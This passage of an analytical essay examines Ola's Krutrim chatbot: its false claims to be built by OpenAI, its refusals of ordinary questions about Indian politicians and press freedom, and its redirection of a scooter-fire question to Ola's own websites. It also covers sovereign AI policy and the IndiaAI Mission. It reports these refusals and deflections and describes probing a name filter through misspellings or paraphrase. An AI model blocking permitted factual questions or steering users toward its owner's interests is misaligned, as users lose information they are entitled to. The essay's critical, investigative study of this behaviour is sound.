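Within a day of the launch, users were sharing a screenshot in which the chatbot wrote, "I am an artificial intelligence created by OpenAI" (Hiral, 2024, *'I'm created by OpenAI,' says AI bot unveiled by Ola's Bhavish*). Benzinga described other screenshots in which it called itself GPT-3.5. Many users concluded that Krutrim was a "wrapper", a service that passes each message to another company's model and shows the reply under its own name. Aggarwal had denied this when he unveiled the model in December 2023, saying in a speech quoted by Analytics India Magazine that it was "not just a wrapper on some existing API", nor an existing model with a little fine-tuning.

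A language model trained on enough ChatGPT conversations will say that OpenAI made it, even if another company did, so the chatbot's claim doesn't prove the users' inference. A model can't look up who built it and learns its answer from its training text. By 2024 that text often included ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online or gathered into free datasets for fine-tuning. Krutrim gave this explanation when Pratik Desai, the founder of a farming chatbot, offered it advice on X. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Ola’s Krutrim is Showing OpenAI as its Creator* reported that the company blamed "a data leakage issue from one of the open-source datasets" it had used for fine-tuning. Krutrim did not name the dataset.

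So the answer is equally consistent with a wrapper and a model Krutrim built itself. If anything, a company running a wrapper could easily hide the problem by adding an instruction to each message that the assistant is called Krutrim.

Other evidence suggests that the chatbot was not a wrapper around GPT-3.5. It got the winner of the 1983 World Cup wrong, a mistake GPT-3.5 would be unlikely to make. Krutrim also says it trained its own model, Krutrim-1, in October and November 2023, so it would have had one to run.

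That doesn't prove that the chatbot ran on Krutrim-1 in February 2024. Krutrim could settle the question with its server logs. Outsiders could also ask a downloaded copy of Krutrim-1 the questions from the old screenshots and see whether it makes the same mistakes. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, but leaked training data is the much more likely explanation.

About a year later, Chirag Gupta, an executive at the car-sales site CarWale, asked the chatbot who had created it, and it again credited a team of developers at OpenAI. Telecomlive's *Ola’s Krutrim faces fresh scrutiny* reported that this revived the doubts about Krutrim's technology. When Krutrim announced Krutrim-2, it gave a somewhat different explanation from the one in 2024, blaming the amount of AI-written text on the web and Krutrim-1's limited capacity for alignment, meaning training to behave as its makers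 want. Both explanations could be true, since ChatGPT's answers could have entered at either stage of training.

The chatbot's repeated claim to be made by OpenAI is better evidence of poor quality control at Krutrim than of who made the model. Kallappa and colleagues list teaching the chatbot its own identity as one of the fine-tuning tasks, and the company had known about the fault for eleven months. Soon after the launch, testers at Analytics India Magazine found that the chatbot wouldn't discuss OpenAI or rival models such as Llama. Krutrim may have blocked the subject instead of training the model to answer correctly. If so, a question that got past the block would still have produced the old answer.

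### What the chatbot refused to discuss

In January 2025, when journalists were testing DeepSeek on subjects that embarrass the Chinese government, Bose ran a similar test on Krutrim. She asked why India had slipped in the press freedom index under Prime Minister Narendra Modi, and which criminal charges Amit Shah, the home minister, had been cleared of. Both times the chatbot replied, "I'm sorry, but my current knowledge is limited on this topic," and invited her to ask something else. The question about Shah was hardly hostile, since a correct answer would have said that he was cleared.

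Bose also asked why Ola's electric scooters were catching fire. The chatbot recommended the websites of Ola Cabs and Ola Electric for "personalized support and accurate information".

Candid.Technology reported that the chatbot also did not answer questions about Modi and the 2002 Gujarat riots, which took place while he was the state's chief minister. According to IT Voice's *Ola's Krutrim AI Faces Backlash Over Censorship and Performance Issues*, some users saw a message saying their question violated the terms of use.

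The refusals began at launch. CDO Magazine reported on 29 February 2024 that the chatbot tended to avoid questions containing keywords related to Modi or Rahul Gandhi, a leader of the opposition Congress party. But it didn't avoid politics altogether. A day earlier, Financial Express' *Krutrim AI rates itself 7/10 on political neutrality* (2024) reported that the chatbot had linked the BJP, Modi's party, to the rise of Hindu nationalism.

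The most careful test was of a different model, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1, which Krutrim began offering from servers in India in February 2025. The China Media Project, a research group, asked Krutrim's version each question twice and compared its answers with those of the original model on outside platforms. Krutrim's version answered sensitive questions about China in detail. On the disputed border, it said that India and China both claimed the land and occupied parts of it, whereas the original called any jointly claimed region Chinese. But it refused all questions about Modi, including who he is, and questions about accusations against his government, which the original discussed at length.

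The group also tested myShakti, a chatbot from the Indian company Yotta that ran on a smaller DeepSeek model. Yotta seemed not to have changed the model. MyShakti listed criticisms of Modi in full and repeated the Chinese government's position on Xinjiang and Taiwan. Krutrim's refusals about Modi therefore came from its own changes, not from DeepSeek.

### Training or a filter?

Krutrim-1's developers trained it on about 20,000 examples on safety topics using Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that can teach a model to refuse. Each example has a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The ratio *r* is how many times as likely the preferred answer has become since DPO training began, divided by the same figure for the rejected answer. The model's score on the example is *r*^β / (1 + *r*^β), where β is a constant, and training pushes this score towards 1.

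The setting β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point, and Krutrim chose 0.1. If the preferred answer has become twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, *r* is 4 and the score is 0.53, barely above the starting score of 0.5, so training keeps widening the gap between the two answers. When the preferred answer is a refusal, the model learns to refuse that question and, less predictably, others like it. Krutrim hasn't published the examples, so outsiders can't tell whether any concerned Indian politicians.

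A filter is a separate program that checks the user's message or the model's answer and can replace the answer with a fixed text. It may search for names on a list or use a second language model to check each answer. Aryan (2025), in *When AI chatbots talk up a storm in India*, quotes the computer scientist Gautam Shroff recommending a second model to check for obscene language.

Most of Krutrim's refusals seem to come from a filter. The chatbot gave the same word-for-word reply to two unrelated questions that named a politician, one about press freedom and the other about criminal charges. It discussed the BJP but avoided questions that mentioned Modi. The hosted DeepSeek model wouldn't even identify the prime minister, which is more likely to result from blocking his name than from training.

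When the China Media Project asked about India's decline in the press freedom index, Krutrim-2 gave a critical answer but Krutrim's DeepSeek refused, so the block didn't cover everything the company ran. The group thought Krutrim had adapted DeepSeek's architecture, but a filter would have been a much easier way to get the refusals. A filter that only blocks couldn't have written the new answers about China, though. Those needed retraining or hidden instructions added to each question.

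The chatbot might have replied "My current knowledge is limited" because it had learned to decline whenever its sources don't contain the answer, although the web has plenty about India's press freedom ranking and an ordinary search would have found some of it.

Anyone could test the explanation by downloading Krutrim-1's weights, which would include any refusals learned in training but not a filter on the company's servers. Testers could also have described Modi without naming him, or misspelled his name, while the chatbot was still online.

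### Law, politics and Ola's business

Krutrim's chatbot launched during a dispute over Google's Gemini. Asked whether Modi was a fascist, Gemini had replied that some experts described his policies as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior minister for information technology, accused Google of breaking India's internet rules, and Google apologised. On 1 March 2024, weeks before a general election, the ministry issued an advisory to AI platforms. According to the Internet Governance Project, it told them to get permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" models and to prevent bias and threats to the electoral process. Chandrasekhar said that start-ups were exempt, but the text did not exempt them.

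Two weeks later the ministry replaced the advisory. The new version dropped the permission requirement, according to JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*. Khan (2024) noted in *MeitY revises advisory on AI and removes requirement of consent* that it kept the clause on bias and elections.

It is doubtful that the advisory applied to Krutrim, although the China Media Project thought it probably did because the Ola group is so large. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that such advisories aren't binding in India. Inc42 said the revised version was addressed to the country's largest social media companies, and Mondaq reported that only eight companies received it. Lawyers told Scroll.in that the internet rule behind the Gemini complaint covers material from third parties, while a chatbot writes its own answers.

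CDO Magazine reported the blocked names the day before the first advisory, so the advisory can't have caused the blocking. The Gemini dispute could have, and a cautious company might well have decided not to risk a minister's anger by answering questions about Modi.

Aryan wrote in March 2025 that ChatGPT and Gemini had also come to avoid all questions about Indian politics and political leaders. Elon Musk's Grok still answered them. According to DW, it became popular in India after a user asked it whether Modi or Rahul Gandhi was more honest. The IT ministry was soon investigating Grok, largely over its abusive language. Krutrim's refusal to discuss politicians was ordinary by comparison with ChatGPT and Gemini, but it conflicted with the promise of a chatbot that would serve India better than foreign ones.

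If the refusals came from legal caution, they should cover politicians of every party, whereas deference to the government would protect Modi and his ministers but not their opponents. The early evidence suggests caution, because the chatbot also avoided Rahul Gandhi's name and was willing to connect the BJP with Hindu nationalism. Krutrim-2's critical answer about press freedom is further evidence against deference. The later tests are less informative because the published questions about Indian politics concerned Modi, Shah and the government, with no matching questions about Congress leaders for comparison.

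Neither motive explains the answer about scooter fires. No election rule protects a scooter company from questions about its products, and the chatbot sent the user to that company's own website. The explanation may be fairly innocent, since the reply reads like a customer service template, which would stop the chatbot from inventing advice about a refund or a repair. But the reply also left a safety question unanswered, and the chatbot's founder ran the scooter company. None of the published tests asked about fires in a rival's scooters, though that would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

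### What Krutrim has published about safety

Krutrim's technical papers and model pages describe its safety training in general terms. Kallappa and colleagues describe DPO and fine-tuning on "sensitive topics", and include a sample answer meant to show that the model favours no religion or caste. The Krutrim-2 page says that DPO improved the model's safety, but gives no measurements. The page also warns that the model may produce biased or toxic text and advises human oversight in sensitive uses.

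Krutrim's *Terms and Conditions* require customers to use its services lawfully, including when generating content. The company's cloud terms disclaim responsibility for the output of third-party services. The chatbot's terms warned that answers could be wrong or offensive and might not reflect the company's views.

No safety test scores from Krutrim can be found, nor any results from red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave before the public does. No policy listing the subjects the chatbot would refuse can be found either, so when it didn't answer a question, users could not tell whether it lacked the knowledge or the company had decided to block the subject.

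*Inspect India Evals* (2026) tested five models, including Sarvam-M, on safety in Indian languages. It included no Krutrim models, though researchers could run the same tests on Krutrim-2. All five models refused every harmful request. Their scores differed on questions about India's digital public services, such as the Aadhaar identity system, where Sarvam-M scored 100% and a small DeepSeek model scored 20%. Every score on that part is a multiple of 20%, so it may have had as few as five questions.

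## What "sovereign AI" means and how far Krutrim provided it

People use "sovereign AI" to mean at least five things: that an Indian owns the company, that the data and computers are in India, that an Indian team trained the model, that Indian engineers designed the chips, or that the model suits Indian languages and culture. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail the rest. For example, an American model on a server in Mumbai keeps Indian data in India, but its owner, training and chips are foreign.

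Krutrim came closest to meeting all five in early 2025:

| Sense of "sovereign" | Krutrim in early 2025 | Krutrim since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Indian ownership | Yes | Yes |
| Data and computing in India | Yes | Yes |
| Models trained by Indians | Krutrim-1 very probably, Krutrim-2 perhaps only in part | No new models |
| Indian chips | Only a plan | No active plan |
| Fit with Indian languages and culture | Good at translation, poor on facts | No chatbot or assistant |

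Krutrim was most clearly sovereign in its ownership. Investors put in $50 million in January 2024 at a $1 billion valuation, which gave them about 5% of the company, so Aggarwal very likely controls it.

### Aggarwal's argument and the move from Azure

Aggarwal's case for Indian AI is mainly about data. He told Outlook Business that India generates more digital data than any other country but that all of it sits in the West, where companies turn it into AI and sell it back to Indians for dollars. "It's the same East India Company all over again," he said, referring to the British trading company that came to rule much of India. He calls the dominance of Google, Meta and Microsoft "techno colonialism".

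In 2024 he acted on this after a quarrel with LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. The site had referred to him as "they" instead of "he", and he accused it in a post on X of trying to "impose a political ideology". He then announced that Ola would leave Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, for Krutrim's own cloud, and invited other Indian companies to do the same.

A dispute about pronouns has little bearing on where a company should keep its data. Microsoft has run Azure data centres in India since 2015, so some of Ola's data may have been in the country already. The move put an Indian company in charge of the computers, which matters if Microsoft or the US government might cut a customer off. It also gave Krutrim's new cloud a large customer. But the cab business was apparently still waiting to move at the end of 2025, and few outside companies accepted the invitation.

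Outlook Business objected that much of Aggarwal's early funding came from global investors, including Japan's SoftBank and the American firm Tiger Global. The objection is fair about Ola but weaker against Krutrim, because outsiders own so little of the company.

### DeepSeek on Indian servers

Krutrim's decision in February 2025 to host DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, is harder to classify as sovereign AI. The China Media Project quotes Aggarwal as arguing that India could use the model, "if securely deployed on Indian servers, to leapfrog our own AI progress". The IT minister had already said on 30 January that Indian companies could host DeepSeek, although India had banned more than 300 Chinese apps over security concerns.

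The ban and the permission are consistent because DeepSeek's own app sends users' messages to DeepSeek's servers, while a company that runs the model on its own computers sends nothing to China. DeepSeek also can't switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. Hosting the model solves the problem of data leaving the country, and it gave Krutrim a reasoning model that it had not managed to build itself. Krutrim also offered the model to developers very cheaply.

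But hosting a model does not change what it has learned. Yotta advertised its DeepSeek-based chatbot, myShakti, as India's first "sovereign" one. When the China Media Project asked it several times who owned Demchok, a disputed area on the Himalayan border, it sometimes placed Demchok in India and sometimes said the area had been Chinese since ancient times. Krutrim corrected its own DeepSeek version's answers about the border but also made it refuse questions about Modi. The China Media Project worries that governments will use such adapted models to control what their citizens read. Nobody has shown that officials asked Krutrim for the refusals, but a model can be under Indian control without serving Indian users well.

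Hosting DeepSeek also weakened Krutrim's case for training models. If a downloaded model on an Indian server is sovereign enough, India can have sovereign AI without paying anyone to train a model.

### An Indian cloud on Nvidia chips

Krutrim's cloud depends on American chips, including Nvidia's A100. Neither Nvidia nor the US government can easily stop a processor that is already running in Bengaluru, so an export ban would hurt later, when Krutrim needed to replace old chips or buy more. A foreign chatbot or cloud service is a more immediate risk because the supplier can withdraw it overnight.

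The risk is real because the United States already restricts GPU exports to protect its lead. In *India’s Foundational Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Model Ambitions*, Palit and Kaur (2026) count heavy dependence on imported GPUs among India's main weaknesses. They describe how China has responded to the restrictions by linking its data centres into a national network that shares out scarce computing power and combines different kinds of chips.

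Krutrim's rivals also depend on foreign chips. According to Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026), the main Indian AI projects, including those of Reliance and Yotta, run on Nvidia's chips. The government's computing programme relies on Nvidia, Intel, AMD, Amazon and Google, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). If sovereign AI requires Indian chips, nobody in India provides it, though Krutrim did plan to design a chip.

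### Should India train its own models?

Nandan Nilekani, who chairs the software company Infosys and led the creation of Aadhaar, is the best-known opponent of training large models in India. He argued in 2024 that India should leave them to Silicon Valley companies with billions of dollars to spend, and instead build useful applications and small models trained on its own data.

Open-weight models have strengthened this argument, because an Indian developer can now start with a good free model, switch when a better one appears, and spend the savings on products for farmers, patients or schools. But applications are risky too. Kruti relied partly on other developers' open models, and Krutrim withdrew it after ten months.

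Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, argued the opposite at the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November 2026. When an Indian asks a foreign system a question, he said, the data leaves the country and helps improve the foreign model, which then attracts more users. "We are exporting data and importing intelligence," he said in Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). He compared this with colonial India, which exported cotton and imported cloth, and warned that the country could become a "digital colony".

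The comparison is weaker than it sounds because a bale of cotton shipped to Lancashire was gone, while Indian companies can still collect and use the same kind of data that Indians give to ChatGPT. Indians also choose ChatGPT, often because it is better. Raghavan's argument about dependence is stronger. The United States and China could use access to their best models as leverage in negotiations, and a country that had never trained a model would need years to learn how. Raghavan also has a commercial interest in the argument. On the day of his speech, Sarvam opened Token Factory, which gives customers access to Sarvam's own models and foreign ones on GPUs in India. That keeps the data in India, but customers who choose the foreign models still depend on foreign developers.

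Palit and Kaur regard the ability to develop language models as strategically necessary for India, but the country spends only about 0.6% of its GDP on research and development and can't match American or Chinese budgets. They recommend that government and industry work together, use open-source models and build skills in stages.

Much of the disagreement is about what would happen if foreign suppliers cut India off. Indian companies could keep running the open-weight models they had already downloaded, which would soon fall behind but still handle most everyday tasks. That is probably good enough for customer service or translation, and Nilekani's approach looks sensible for those uses. Older models would be a worse fallback for cybersecurity or defence, where an opponent might have the newest one. The case for training models in India is therefore strongest for a few sensitive uses, and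 doesn't by itself justify a general chatbot like Krutrim's.

Nilekani and Raghavan agree that AI in India needs to work by voice. Nilekani sees voice as the only practical way to bring it to all Indians, hundreds of millions of whom still use basic phones. Raghavan wants it to support both voice and Indian languages from the start.

### The IndiaAI Mission

India's government has decided to fund both models and applications. In March 2024 the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.2 billion. The electronics and IT ministry's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to parliament, shows that 44% of this was for computing, ₹1,971 crore for a centre to develop Indian models, and ₹689 crore for applications. Work on safe and trusted AI got ₹20 crore, about 0.2% of the total.

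The government mostly subsidises GPUs that cloud companies already own or will buy. Companies bid an hourly price for each kind of chip, the lowest bid sets the rate, and other bidders can join by matching it. Approved users then get up to 40% off. For one version of Nvidia's H100, the lowest bid was ₹170 an hour against a market price of ₹480, according to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The lowest bid fell to ₹153 in the next round. With 40% off, that becomes ₹92, the H100 rate reported in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025). At this price, the estimated 70,000 or so chip-hours for Krutrim-1's training run would have cost about $75,000.

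By July 2025 the programme had 34,381 GPUs, more than three times its original target. Use seems to have grown more slowly. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had approved 9.3 million subsidised GPU-hours for 237 projects by August 2026. Running together, the 34,381 GPUs would provide that many hours in about 11 days. The figure may leave out some of the computing for the large model builders, which would make the gap between capacity and use smaller.

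The government invited proposals for Indian models in January 2025 and had received 506 by the end of April. It picked Sarvam first, on 26 April. A month later it added three more start-ups, according to the Ministry of Electronics & IT's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). Soket AI was to build a general model with 120 billion parameters, Gnani AI a voice model, and Gan AI a text-to-speech model.

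Eight more organisations followed in September 2025, including Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. Several had narrow aims. Entrepreneur describes a model from NeuroDX that reads brain signals to help detect neurological disorders, and one from Shodh AI for discovering new materials. BharatGen gets the most support, worth at least ₹900 crore, according to IMPRI's *From Proposals to Products*.

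### Krutrim's part in the programme

Krutrim apparently applied to the Indian government to build a foundational AI model. Inc42's *Govt Receives 67 Proposals For Building AI Foundational Model* listed it among the early applicants, based on an unnamed official's remarks to The Indian Express. No official list of applicants seems to be public.

The government did not choose Krutrim for its AI Mission in 2025. Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders* names all twelve organisations selected by September, and Krutrim isn't one of them. By August 2026 the government had approved 20 proposals. Krutrim could in principle have submitted one of the later ones, but by then it had paused its language models.

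The record on computing is more complete. In December 2024, MeitY named all 19 companies that had bid in the first round to supply GPUs, and Krutrim was not among them. Ten qualified. The ministry's list for the next round has seven names, four of them new, which brings the total to the 14 suppliers the government had in July 2025. Krutrim isn't among the seven either, though it could have applied and failed at an earlier stage. The third round added no new suppliers, according to the programme's chief executive in TelecomLive's *Third tender set to add 3,800 GPUs to IndiaAI GPU cluster*. A fifteenth supplier had joined by August 2026, but ANI's report doesn't name it.

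Krutrim almost certainly supplied no GPUs to the programme in its first year. This is surprising for an Indian cloud company that badly needed customers from outside the Ola group. It may not have had enough GPUs to spare, or found the prices too low. The lowest bids for H100s were often less than half the market rate, and a small cloud company could easily lose money at that price.

### Sarvam

Sarvam is the obvious company to compare with Krutrim. Raghavan and Pratyush Kumar founded it in 2023, and like Krutrim it is based in Bengaluru and develops models for Indian languages. According to IMPRI, the government gave Sarvam subsidised access to about 4,000 GPUs. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reported that the state is set to take a 1% to 2% stake in return.

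In February 2026, after Krutrim had stopped, Sarvam released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. The larger one has slightly fewer than the 120 billion parameters Sarvam had promised the government, but nearly nine times as many as Krutrim-2. In June, Sarvam raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, with about $66 million more to come. The software company HCLTech provided $150 million of this, according to CNA's *Indian AI model developer Sarvam raises US$234 million* (2026). Ghosh's *Made In India AI Startup Sarvam Becomes Unicorn After Funding By HCL* (2026) puts HCLTech's stake at 10.5%.

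American investors also took part, and in August Nvidia joined them in a $75 million extension of the round, Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam AI Onboards Nvidia As Strategic Investor*. Sarvam is therefore ahead of Krutrim in training models but probably has more foreign shareholders, including Nvidia, which also makes the chips Sarvam uses.

Sarvam now plans a model with a trillion parameters, for uses such as coding and cybersecurity. The company says its services handle about 10 million requests a day from other companies' software and transcribe more than 500,000 hours of audio a month (Ghosh, 2026, *Made In India AI Sarvam To Build 1-Trillion-Parameter Model*). Even if these figures were ten times too high, Sarvam's services would still get far more use than Krutrim's models ever seem to have had.

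It's hard to argue that Krutrim stopped because it had always been the poorer company. Sarvam had released its large models before the June round, and Krutrim had about $300 million in all if the money Aggarwal announced arrived in full. Krutrim's money may well have run short by late 2025, though.

State support probably helped Sarvam more. Renting 4,000 H100s for a year at ₹153 per GPU per hour costs over ₹530 crore, and a 40% discount would save about ₹214 crore, or more than $20 million. The government's backing may also have reassured investors. But the government judged applicants partly on their teams and experience, so it may have picked a company that would have done well anyway. Support didn't guarantee quick results either. According to ANI, the August 2026 reply to parliament mentioned models from only four of the chosen organisations.

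Focus also seems to have mattered. Krutrim took on chips, a cloud service, maps, models and a consumer app within two years, while Sarvam concentrated on language and speech and opened Token Factory only after it had models to sell. But Sarvam also calls itself a "full-stack" company, so ambition alone can't have been Krutrim's mistake. The order of work may have mattered more. Former employees' accounts of shifting goals and impossible deadlines at Krutrim fit this explanation, but nobody has published a similar investigation of Sarvam, and its staff might have complaints too.

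Comparing only these two companies cannot separate these causes, because Sarvam differed from Krutrim in all of them at once. Sarvam could also still fail. In November 2026 it hired the former head of Google Cloud in India as its president, and Business Today's *Sarvam’s next big bet* (2026) described its bigger test as turning research into a sustainable global business. Comparing the model builders the government chose with those it narrowly rejected would better measure the effect of state support, but the government would have to publish its rankings of the 506 proposals.
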